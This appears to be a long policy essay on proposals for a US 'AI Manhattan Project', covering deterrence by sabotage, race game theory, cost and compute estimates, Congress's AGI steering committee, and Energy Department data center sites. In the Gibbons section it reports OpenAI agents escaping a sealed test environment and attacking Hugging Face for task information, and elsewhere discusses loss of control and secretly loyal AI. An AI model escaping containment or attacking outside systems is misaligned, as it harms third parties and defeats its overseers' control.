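Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States would fail if it tried to protect its data centers. No current defense can shield an above-ground building from hypersonic missiles. An underground site would take three to five times as long to build and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and an insider could still sabotage it. They would rather keep both countries vulnerable, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missile defenses in 1972. They suggest that governments agree to leave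 data centers unfortified, build them far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody mistakes an ordinary commercial service for an attempt to build superintelligence.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a more specific American project than the Commission proposed. In the paper, top researchers would build superintelligence at a desert compound, easily visible to satellites, to gain a monopoly on power. The Commission wanted contracts with many companies and did not ask for a compound or a monopoly. Because those companies' data centers are already in many places, such a program would be harder to destroy with missiles, though hackers could still reach it.

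The larger doubt is whether China would attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose a race, but they see several reasons it might not. Superintelligence remains theoretical, so political leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage to stop a project. And since both countries have nuclear weapons, it is hard to imagine either starting a war over something that looks harmless. They cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, whose response to MAIM is titled "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work".

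Rendall and colleagues do not rule out a Chinese attack. In the Cuban missile crisis the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles nearby, and they think China might take a similar risk if American AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. But China would struggle to tell whether this was happening, because nobody can count AI capability the way satellites count missiles, and even a model's developers cannot be sure how good it will be until they have trained it. China may therefore wait for proof until it is too late to act, or attack early and start a war over a system that poses no serious threat.

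MAIM is therefore most believable as a threat of spying and quiet sabotage, which carry little risk of war. But quiet sabotage is a poor deterrent because training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons. A company might blame a software bug and start again without realizing it had been attacked.

It is also unclear why the threat would apply only to a government project. Hendrycks and colleagues say that powerful corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects." If a private company could reach superintelligence, China would have much the same reason to stop it. An official program would make American intentions more obvious, however, and China might respond by starting a crash program of its own, which would be much safer than bombing a site in Texas.

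### Whether a race would defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, wrote their reply a month after the Commission's report. They accept, for the sake of argument, two premises behind the case for racing:

1. The first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons.
2. States are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care most about their own survival.

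If the first premise is false, winning the race would bring no great advantage, and if the second is false, the United States has less reason to fear that China is trying to win. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes both premises should also expect the race to be extremely dangerous.

The first danger is war, because China has good reason to attack the American project if it understands what is at stake. China might not attack if it failed to notice the project, but large data centers are hard to hide. It might also hold off if it expected to win the race itself, but then the United States would have no comfortable lead and no time to spare for safety. Good security does not solve the problem, because China has more reason to attack if it cannot keep up by stealing the model.

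The United States could also lose control of the system. A rival could match slow improvements, so only a very rapid jump in ability would give the leader a decisive advantage. Such a jump would leave researchers the least time to work out how to control the system.

Even if the system did what its owners wanted, they would be a small group of Americans with the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over China. They might use it to stage a coup. Katzke and Futerman point out that this would undermine the democracy the project is meant to defend.

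They use game theory to argue that countries can avoid all this. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither did. In a trust dilemma, each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does. Katzke and Futerman think an AI race is a trust dilemma and illustrate it with the scores below, where higher is better. (Their printed table works only if the column player's score comes first. Here the American score comes first.)

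| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States and China can settle on mutual restraint or on a race, depending on what each expects of the other. If China holds back, the United States does better by also holding back (10 points) than by racing (2). If China races, the United States does better by racing (1) than by holding back (0). The same is true for China.

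Raising the score for racing alone from 2 to 12 produces a prisoner's dilemma:

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| US races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now the United States and China each do better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and score 1 each, though each would have scored 10 if neither had raced.

The disagreement is therefore about whether a country that raced alone would end up better off than it would under mutual restraint. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10 to the United States, a clean victory is worth 15, and any other result of racing alone is worth 0. A clean victory requires the country to avoid a war, keep control of the system and remain a democracy. If it has an 80 percent chance of managing each of these, and the chances are independent, it has a 51 percent chance of managing all three.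 Racing alone is then worth about 7.7, less than restraint, and the game is a trust dilemma. If each chance is 90 percent, the overall chance is 73 percent, racing alone is worth 10.9, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. So fairly small disagreements about the dangers can lead to opposite policies.

Even in a trust dilemma, the United States has to decide whether to trust China. Let *q* be the probability that China holds back. Using the scores in the first table, holding back scores 10*q* on average, and racing scores 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is better whenever *q* is greater than 1/9, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman conclude from this kind of reasoning that inspections could be far from perfect and still sustain an agreement.

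But in their table, being left behind scores only one point lower than a mutual race. A state that cared above all about survival would surely score being left behind much lower. If it scored −50 and nothing else changed, the United States would need to be about 86 percent sure that China would hold back before doing so itself.

An example in Katzke and Futerman's own paper also supports the case for racing. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state concerned with survival would go ahead. An agreement would change that decision only if it brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent, which would require good inspections. They could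 correctly reply that going ahead also risks war and a coup, but the argument would then again depend on how large those risks are.

Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about inspections because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers that satellites could see. But companies such as OpenAI and Google also need them for their commercial products. An inspector could not tell from a building's size whether the chips inside were training a chatbot or something much more dangerous.

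*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. These arguments apply less clearly to AGI, the Commission's stated goal. Katzke and Futerman focus on superintelligence because a country might benefit from AGI mainly by using it throughout its economy, so who built it first would matter less.

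### Manhattan or Apollo

Chessen and Martell (2025) take that view of AGI in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat who works at the think tank RAND, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They want a very large national program, but one modeled on Apollo, the civilian effort that put Americans on the moon.

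Chessen and Martell expect AGI, unlike a bomb, to be useful in medicine, education, government, and defense, and they think the country that uses it best will gain more than the one that invents it. Their program would therefore pay for AI education and for local offices that help small businesses adopt AI, the way agricultural extension offices help farmers. It would also fund more electricity generation, safety research, shared data, and technical approaches that companies ignore.

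They think secrecy would work against these aims because people do not adopt technology they distrust. Nuclear power, they say, caused only 11 deaths in the United States over 70 years but lost public support because people associated it with bombs and invisible radiation. This explanation is a little too simple, since high construction costs also badly hurt the industry. Their warning that the United States might lose a contest to build the most infrastructure is stronger. China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States.

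A supporter of the Commission could reply that Apollo was a race too, with a single goal and a deadline. The programs Chessen and Martell propose look more like a general technology policy than a moonshot. Teaching a country to use AI also takes years. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a leader could make a decade of progress in a year, the contest might be over before the teaching had much effect. If AI spreads more slowly, as earlier technologies did, Chessen and Martell have the better plan.

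The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the real lessons of the wartime project are talent and steady research funding, rather than secrecy and central control. It claims that China is applying these lessons better than the United States. A government could follow them without taking charge of any company.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects more broadly to how officials compare AI with nuclear weapons. The military keeps its warheads "safe, secure, and under positive control", but AI companies make money by getting their models to as many people as possible. The models can also escape on their own, a risk Groves did not face with the bomb when he guarded Los Alamos against spies. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a supposedly sealed test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging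 Face to get information for their task.

Gibbons thinks the comparison is useful in one respect, because it draws attention to how much power a few individuals hold. A president can order a nuclear launch alone, but voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic answer to investors. She wants rules that apply to every developer and enough time for the government to deal with the dangers, and a race would make that time hard to find. But her complaint about unelected executives could support a larger government role in building AGI as well as regulating it.

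She also recalls the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be building a bomb. Einstein later called signing it his greatest regret. American investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the Manhattan Project carried on. A race for AGI could likewise continue after the fear that started it had proved unfounded. But Einstein could not have known in 1939 how far Germany would get, and a president deciding about AGI today would face the same uncertainty about a rival.

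The historian Adam Tooze makes a different criticism of such comparisons in *Against historic normalization* (2026), arguing that people tend to choose historical analogies with reassuring endings, often without admitting it. The United States got the atomic bomb first, and the world survived the arms race that followed, but Congress can't infer much from either fact about how a race for AGI would end.

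### One project and too much power

If the government copied the Manhattan Project closely, it would have to combine work that several competing companies now do separately. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs the arguments for and against this. Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, published it two weeks after the Commission's report.

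Serious arguments support a single project. Western companies would no longer have to cut corners on safety to keep up with one another. The project would have more chips than any one of them, so it might increase the American lead over China. A larger lead could make development safer, because a country that is two years ahead can spend a year testing its systems and still finish first. Security might also improve, since there would be fewer organizations to protect and the government would help protect them.

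Forethought finds a complication in each of these arguments. Regulation could restrain reckless competition without a merger, and companies sometimes compete to look safer. A single project might be slow and bureaucratic. China might respond by pooling its own resources, and then the American lead would not grow. The project would also be a more tempting target for thieves, who might start trying to steal from it before its defenses were ready.

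The strongest objection is that a single project would have too much power. When several companies are developing AGI, each has to win customers and has rivals who understand the technology well enough to notice misconduct. A single project could keep its best systems for itself. Its staff could secretly train an AI to be loyal to them or to a particular politician, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to discover it. The project would also work more closely with the White House, which would remove another check. Forethought thinks all of this would increase the risk of a coup and, at worst, of a permanent dictatorship. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that, after a large enough burst of AI progress, the first successful project could become the de facto government of the world.

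Careful design could reduce the danger. For example, the central project could train and test the basic model, then share it with private companies that would adapt it and compete to sell it. But officials could abandon that arrangement later, and Forethought has seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own rules. Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good.

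Forethought holds this view with little confidence. It could be wrong if only a central project could keep the weights safe, if Congress proved unable to regulate several companies, or if losing control of AI were a much greater danger than a coup. Forethought's comparison of those two dangers depends partly on its estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is below 10 percent. Someone with a higher estimate could accept the rest of the analysis and still prefer one project.

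Some people argue that a single project is inevitable, so it would be better to start designing a good one now. Forethought disagrees. Training could become so expensive that only a few developers can afford it, but the market could support at least two if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train. The government could also protect national security through defense contracts without merging developers. The objection to a single project therefore applies only partly to the Commission's proposal. It would apply more strongly if officials gave one company most of the money and priority access to chips.

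Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers an alternative in which several governments develop AGI together. This would prevent any one of them from controlling it alone, but Hendrycks and colleagues observed in 2025 that policymakers had shown less interest in an international project than in a national one.

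## What the program would have cost, and what Congress did

The Commission did not specify a budget for its AGI program, but it named the program after the Manhattan Project, whose well-known cost suggests a scale.

### A Manhattan Project in today's economy

At its peak, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP). Berg and Ho (2025) use this share in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. US GDP in 1944 was about $224 billion, so 0.4 percent was roughly $900 million, a little under half of the project's total cost of $2 billion.

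US GDP in 2026 is about $32 trillion:

0.004 × $32 trillion = $128 billion

That figure covers only the peak year, but it is more than four times the $30 billion that the entire Manhattan Project cost at today's prices. The $30 billion is adjusted only for inflation, so it shows what the same plants and labor would cost now, but the economy is about ten times larger even after inflation. The share of GDP is the better guide to what an equally serious national effort would cost, because it measures how much of its output the country gave up. If the whole program also matched the wartime project's share of GDP, it would cost around $290 billion over several years.

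A sum of $128 billion is about ten times what Congress has appropriated for all Defense Production Act activities since fiscal year 2020. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent far more, about $410 billion, on capital projects in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to Financial Times figures in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans.

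| | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year, scaled to 2026 | $128 billion | 0.4 percent |
| NASA, Apollo-era peak, scaled to 2026 | $256 billion | 0.8 percent |
| Four technology companies, 2025 | $410 billion | 1.3 percent |
| Four technology companies, planned for 2026 | $725 billion | 2.3 percent |

The four companies plan to spend an average of about $181 billion each in 2026, more than a federal program of Manhattan Project size would have to spend in its biggest year.

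This comparison overstates how much the companies spend on a race to AGI. Their capital spending includes Amazon's warehouses and data centers in other countries, and many of their new chips will run existing products rather than train better models. But the total omits researchers' salaries, most electricity costs, and other companies' data centers. The companies also compete with each other, so much of their work is duplicated.

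Spending $128 billion in federal money would not necessarily add $128 billion worth of computing power. TSMC can make a limited number of advanced chips a year. If the government bid for chips that Microsoft or Google would otherwise have bought, part of its money would only raise the price.

### How much computing power the money could buy

Berg and Ho estimated what a national project could achieve if it pooled the private sector's chips and spent at the rate of the Apollo program, which they put at $244 billion a year using 2025 GDP. They neither recommended nor predicted such a project. They measured the result in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model.

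Their first estimate starts with the budget. They assume three years of spending, with 80 percent of the money going to hardware. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar it costs, and they expect chips to improve by 30 percent a year. The project then runs all its chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 percent of their maximum speed. A less precise number format doubles the amount of arithmetic:

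0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Their second estimate assumes that Nvidia's sales keep growing on trend and that the project gathers most of the resulting chips in the United States, giving it the equivalent of 27 million H100s. Berg and Ho say these could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, although the speed assumptions from their first estimate would give closer to 1.8 × 10²⁹. Their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4 and 500 times that of xAI's Grok 3, the largest training run they knew of in July 2025.

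The chips would need about 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. This estimate assumes large gains in efficiency, since 27 million actual H100s would need about 38 gigawatts. Berg and Ho think the United States could find the electricity. Developers were already planning to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the plants for the project might cost only $8 billion. The government could use the Defense Production Act to give priority to orders for turbines and other equipment.

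They also suggest using the Act to requisition electricity from nearby power plants, but the Act no longer allows requisitions. A president would have to rely on priority orders instead. Presidents Clinton and Bush used such orders in early 2001 to require suppliers to keep selling natural gas to a struggling California utility.

A national project would bring forward a training run 500 times the size of Grok 3's by a little under two years, which is less than the project's scale might suggest. An earlier Epoch AI report examined whether the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold each year. At that rate, a run of that size would arrive without the project around the middle of 2029, about four and a half years after Grok 3's release in February 2025. Berg and Ho attribute about one year of the saving to pooling alone, since putting everyone's chips under one organization would give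 it four or five times as much computing power as the largest single developer.

More than a year later, the four companies' planned spending for 2026 is about three times Berg and Ho's annual budget, but they remain competitors with separate data centers. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating site, at about 946 megawatts. The training run Berg and Ho describe would need a site nearly eight times that size, unless its developers could spread the work over several locations. A national project that began now would have about one year to meet Berg and Ho's date, instead of two and a half.

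Berg and Ho acknowledge other obstacles. A war over Taiwan might prompt the government to start such a project, but it would also cut off the supply of chips. Developers also need time for smaller experiments before a giant training run, and money can shorten that time only so much. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train and required more human effort than expected, perhaps partly for this reason.

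### When money can buy AGI

Even a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP might not produce AGI. Whether a government can buy AGI with a large enough budget depends on how much of the underlying science remains to be done. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) asks how anyone could tell that AGI was only a "Manhattan Project" away.

Levin and Maas imagine the United States spending 40 percent of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932. It would probably still have had no atomic bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. Ten years later, physicists had divided the work into problems that engineers could tackle separately, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives. Levin and Maas say such a problem has a large "surface area", meaning that many people can work on different parts of it at once. When AGI research reaches this stage, it will be on what they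 call a "runway", and a massive project could finish in a few years what might otherwise take more than a decade.

A government can misjudge when to start such a project. From 1983 to 1993, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative, in pursuit of what Levin and Maas consider AGI. They think the program started far too early, when researchers barely understood what the goal required. A runway may also never appear, because AGI might depend on a single discovery that nobody can schedule.

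Levin and Maas suggest six signs that a runway is near:

1. Researchers can list the problems that remain and explain how solving them would produce AGI.
2. They can predict how much progress a given amount of data or computing power will bring.
3. Progress depends more on equipment than on rare insights.
4. There are several ways around each likely obstacle.
5. Experiments give results quickly.
6. Companies and governments start behaving as if AGI were close.

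In 2020 they thought the field had probably not reached the runway, partly because no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, though several technology companies could easily have paid that much. Companies are now spending hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly on equipment, which suggests that the field has reached the runway and also fits the third sign. But investors can be wrong, and AI can earn a great deal of money without becoming AGI, so the spending does not prove that anyone knows how to build it. The second sign is only partly present. Developers can predict fairly well how more computing power will improve a model's ability to predict text, but they can't tell from this how much they need for AGI.

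The spending also creates a problem for Levin and Maas's idea of a national sprint, which they defined roughly as a program with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, beyond the means of any private company. In 2020, when OpenAI had spent an estimated $12 million on computing power to train GPT-3, a government could easily have funded such a program. Ten times the four companies' plans for 2026 would be more than $7 trillion, over a fifth of US GDP. If AGI is close enough for a sprint to reach it, private companies are already sprinting, and Congress could add to their effort but not far exceed it.

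Levin and Maas also foresaw the kind of argument Kuiken made for the Commission's proposal. Once leaders believe their own country could sprint to AGI, they will assume a rival could too, and may start first even if they are unsure the science is ready. To reduce this danger, Levin and Maas wanted researchers to develop public measures of how close the field was.

### What Congress passed

The Commission's report came at an awkward time for new spending. Less than three weeks later, House and Senate negotiators released their final text of the fiscal 2025 defense authorization act. In March 2025, Congress funded the government for the rest of the fiscal year mostly at the previous year's levels. The July 2025 tax and spending law gave the Energy Department $150 million for AI models for science, work that later became part of the Genesis Mission. The $150 million is about 0.1 percent of $128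 billion.

Lawmakers were becoming more interested in AGI itself. The House select committee on China discussed it at a hearing in June 2025, where Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testified. In December, House and Senate negotiators agreed on a defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 that would require the Pentagon to set up a committee on AGI and other advanced AI, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). The act became law on 18 December.

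Section 1535 of the act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), gave the secretary of defense until 1 April 2026 to establish the committee. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. Most of the other members are senior Pentagon officials and the second-ranking officers of the armed services. The committee has to write a policy for evaluating and using systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", forecast which technologies could lead to it, and plan how commanders could override an AI system. It must also estimate the money, staff and infrastructure the Pentagon would need.

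The Commission wanted the government to race to acquire AGI. Section 1535 instead directs the Pentagon to prepare for AGI, whoever builds it. The section does not define AGI or order anyone to develop a model or contract with an AI company.

The committee must assess "any pursuit or development" of AGI by American adversaries, which could fill the largest gap in the Commission's case. The deputy secretary must report the findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. If the Pentagon has good evidence that China is racing to build AGI, the report would be an obvious place to present it, though it may have a classified annex.

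It is unclear whether the committee exists. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found no public sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had met the April deadline or that the committee had held a meeting. The Pentagon did not have to announce either, so both may have happened without public notice. In a March letter, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a briefing within 60 days on his plans for the committee.

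Basumallik and colleagues see a risk that the committee will become a formality. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and required only one meeting every three months, so it might meet three or four times before its report is due. Its members already have demanding jobs and could hand the work to subordinates with less authority. The committee expires on 31 December 2027, which leaves 11 months after the report to act on its findings, but Congress set no deadlines for that period.

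The Pentagon's leaders have been more eager to move fast. In a January 2026 memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo set policy for how the military adopts AI, which it can do quickly by buying models from private companies. Basumallik and colleagues highlight several AI measures in the House and Senate drafts of the next defense act, including rules on autonomous weapons, incident reporting and competition between suppliers.

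### The recommendation that succeeded

Trump and Congress did much more to carry out another of the Commission's key recommendations from 2024, which was that Congress end a duty exemption for imports worth $800 or less. Chinese retailers such as Shein and Temu used the exemption to send cheap goods directly to American customers. Trump ended it for goods from China and Hong Kong in May 2025 and suspended it for the rest of the world that August. In the July 2025 tax and spending law, Congress repealed it, starting in July 2027, for commercial shipments.

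The Commission can't take much credit for ending the exemption. Members of both parties had been trying to restrict it for years, and the Biden administration had proposed limits two months before the report came out. Ending the exemption was also far easier than creating an AGI program. American manufacturers and unions wanted the change, it would bring in revenue, and lawmakers only had to remove a provision from an existing law. An AGI program would have required them to choose an agency, find tens of billions of dollars and decide what to spend it on.

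### The Commission's later priorities

The economic statecraft body listed first in the next report from the Commission (USCC) would strengthen export controls and sanctions. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025) names offices in the Commerce, Treasury and State Departments that should join it. The Commission also asked Congress for a major initiative in quantum technology. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes the Commission on the advantages that would go to "whoever leads in quantum (and artificial intelligence)".

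In March 2026 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission repeated its definition of AGI in *Two Loops*, its paper on AI in Chinese industry. The Commission warned that China could gain an advantage from the real-world data its factories and logistics companies generate by using open models, even if American models kept scoring higher on benchmarks. If so, winning a race to AGI might matter less than the 2024 recommendation implied.

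Schriver and Kuiken, the two commissioners who had defended the AGI proposal to Axios, were chair and vice chair by the time USCC published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on 18 November. The AI proposals described in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) are mainly defensive. The Commission wants independent security assessments before Americans use Chinese open models for sensitive purposes such as critical infrastructure. It also wants companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales will not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. Like the DX rating the Commission proposed in 2024, the certification requirement would reserve scarce chips for American use, but it would not require a federal AGI program.

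Congress has become more interested in restraining AI, but bills to do so have struggled. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January 2027, though Trump will still be able to veto their bills. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes growing bipartisan support for proposals that range from mandatory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence. Members of both parties are also seeking tighter controls on chip exports in this year's defense bill (Lau and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

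## The Energy Department's "Manhattan Project 2" and the data center program of 2025

Energy Secretary Chris Wright was the next official after the Commission to call for a new Manhattan Project. Unlike the commissioners, he controlled land, staff and a budget. His department still owns much of the original project. The Atomic Energy Commission took over the Army's bomb laboratories and plants in 1947, and they later passed to the Department of Energy.

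### What Wright said

Wright, who had run an oil and gas company before joining the government, first made the comparison on 24 February 2025, three weeks into the job. Outside J. Robert Oppenheimer's former house in Los Alamos, he told reporters that "AI is the next Manhattan Project". In *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’*, Laskey quotes him calling AI "a very powerful new tool" that would matter in defense, economics and science.

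Wright repeated the idea at Oak Ridge on 28 February. "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," he said, according to WUOT's *‘We’re at the start of Manhattan Project 2’* (2025). He compared China to Nazi Germany as the rival in the race, and warned that the United States would lose unless it unleashed its entrepreneurs and builders. He said the government's job was to "help enable the industry to run fast and hard". That is a much smaller role for the state than in 1942, when the Army hired industry to do what the government wanted.

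Most of what Wright wanted the government to do concerned electricity. He said that to come out ahead in AI, "we have to win the energy race" (Biefeldt, 2025, *DOE Secretary Chris Wright visits ORNL*). He told the same audience that the country also needed more power for factories returning from abroad. The Trump administration already wanted to expand energy production, and AI was an additional reason to do so.

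Wright was visiting for a "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session" held by OpenAI and nine national laboratories, in which researchers tried frontier models on their own problems and judged the answers. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* adds that Anthropic took part. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, stood beside Wright at the press conference. In a statement that day, printed in the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025), Wright called the session an important step but said that "first, we must unleash our energy dominance".

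Wright described a race for leadership in AI generally, and none of these accounts quotes or describes him mentioning AGI. He wanted the government to contribute energy, and he presented science as one of the benefits.

Wright and his staff kept using the phrase that year, but they applied it to different things. In April, Wright said the "global race for AI dominance" was the next Manhattan Project. The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* reported a July post on X in which he called the AI race the second Manhattan Project. Later that month he said that putting data centers on federal land would "accelerate the next Manhattan Project", and in September one of his officials called work at Oak Ridge "Manhattan Project 2.0". By the end of November, the administration was also comparing the Genesis Mission, its AI-for-science program, to the Manhattan Project. Gibbons cites Wright's phrase and the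 Commission's recommendation as examples of the same analogy, but the Commission had asked for a program to acquire AGI, while Wright mostly wanted power plants and data centers.

### The offer to developers

The plan to put data centers on federal land began under President Biden. On 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, he ordered the Defense and Energy Departments each to find at least three sites that companies could lease for "frontier AI data centers". These were data centers able to train models at or beyond the state of the art. The companies would pay for construction and supply enough new clean power to run the sites. Biden also set conditions on security, American-made chips and evaluating models for national security risks.

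Trump at first said he would not rescind the order, according to CoStar's *Trump administration offers federal lands for data center development*. In July he revoked it and issued his own, which dropped those conditions and focused on faster permits. It also directed the Commerce Department to offer financial support to large data center projects, possibly including loans, grants and agreements to buy their output.

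The Energy Department had already started looking for developers. In April it named 16 possible sites and aimed to have data centers operating by the end of 2027, according to its *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025). MeriTalk reported that construction could begin by the end of 2025. On 24 July the department chose four sites to offer first: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation, the Paducah plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The department might choose private partners by the end of the year, according to its *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025).

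In Idaho, the department was offering little besides land. It had identified nearly 44,000 acres there that companies might lease, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). A successful applicant would negotiate a long-term lease, pay rent mostly in cash, and bear the cost of building, running and eventually removing everything on the site. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) told clients that the department would provide no funding, though they could apply separately for federal loans.

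Developers could not use the department's internal power lines or its water rights either. *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that they would have to generate their own electricity or arrange a utility connection, and buy water rights on the open market.

The department did promise quick environmental reviews. A federal agency normally has to study the environmental effects of a project before approving it, but it can skip the full study for kinds of work it has already judged to do little harm. According to Hogan Lovells, the department planned to use these exemptions liberally. Part of the benefit, though, was relief from a delay that federal land creates, because leasing the land is itself a federal action that can trigger a review. A developer on private land may not need a review at all.

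The other sites had similar terms. Companies would have to pay the full cost of the Oak Ridge projects, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025), which also contains the "Manhattan Project 2.0" remark. The government would keep the land, and the tenant would own the buildings and computers. These published terms gave the government no share in any model a tenant trained.

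### What had been built by late 2026

The program missed its early dates. By the end of November 2026 it had apparently not produced a working data center anywhere.

| Site | Developer | Planned data center | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy | 10 gigawatts | Groundbreaking in March 2026; first section due in 2028 or 2029 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield | 1.8 gigawatts | Developer chosen in July 2026; completion due in 2031 |
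| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 gigawatt | Lease negotiations announced in July 2026 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | None | Department turned down the proposals for now |
| Idaho National Laboratory | None announced | None announced | Department had planned to choose developers by 19 December 2025 |

Wright had announced "Manhattan Project 2" at Oak Ridge. Companies submitted proposals for two parcels there, one of which included part of the site of K-25, a wartime uranium enrichment plant. In August 2026, a department spokesman said the department would concentrate on Ohio and Kentucky instead but did not explain why, according to Hellbender Press' *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge — for now* (2026). He did not rule out building data centers at Oak Ridge later.

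The contractor Amentum has won the right to negotiate a lease at Savannah River, but the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency says this is not a final award (NNSA, 2026). Amentum would build about two gigawatts of generating capacity on the site, starting with natural gas and moving to nuclear power.

The Paducah project is larger. Brookfield, an investment company, would develop and run the data center, while NextEra Energy would build and own the gas plant and batteries that supply it. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion. In July, the developers said in Paducah American Energy Hub's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the work was still in its early stages, and they had not yet decided where to build the power plant.

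Portsmouth, the largest project, was on the list of 16 sites but not among the four that the department chose in July 2025. In March 2026 the department announced that SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, would build a 10-gigawatt data center there, with about 10 gigawatts of new power generation. SB Energy is leasing the federal land and has promised to help pay for cleaning up the old uranium plant, according to the Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026). The promised cleanup money gives the department a reason to want the project that is unrelated to a race with China.

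In August, OpenAI agreed to lease about eight gigawatts of the campus for 20 years. SB Energy will build, own and operate the buildings, and the chipmaker Nvidia will invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. Eight gigawatts is slightly more than Berg and Ho estimated for a national project that pooled the country's chips for one giant training run. But OpenAI would get this capacity in stages through 2032 and would presumably use much of it to serve customers.

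OpenAI's first buildings may not stand on federal property. SB Energy's permit applications cover a little over 1,000 acres of private land around the old plant (Forster, 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*), although the department had described a first phase of 189 acres on its own site. If the private land is developed first, the federal government will have contributed mainly by attracting the project and helping arrange its power supply.

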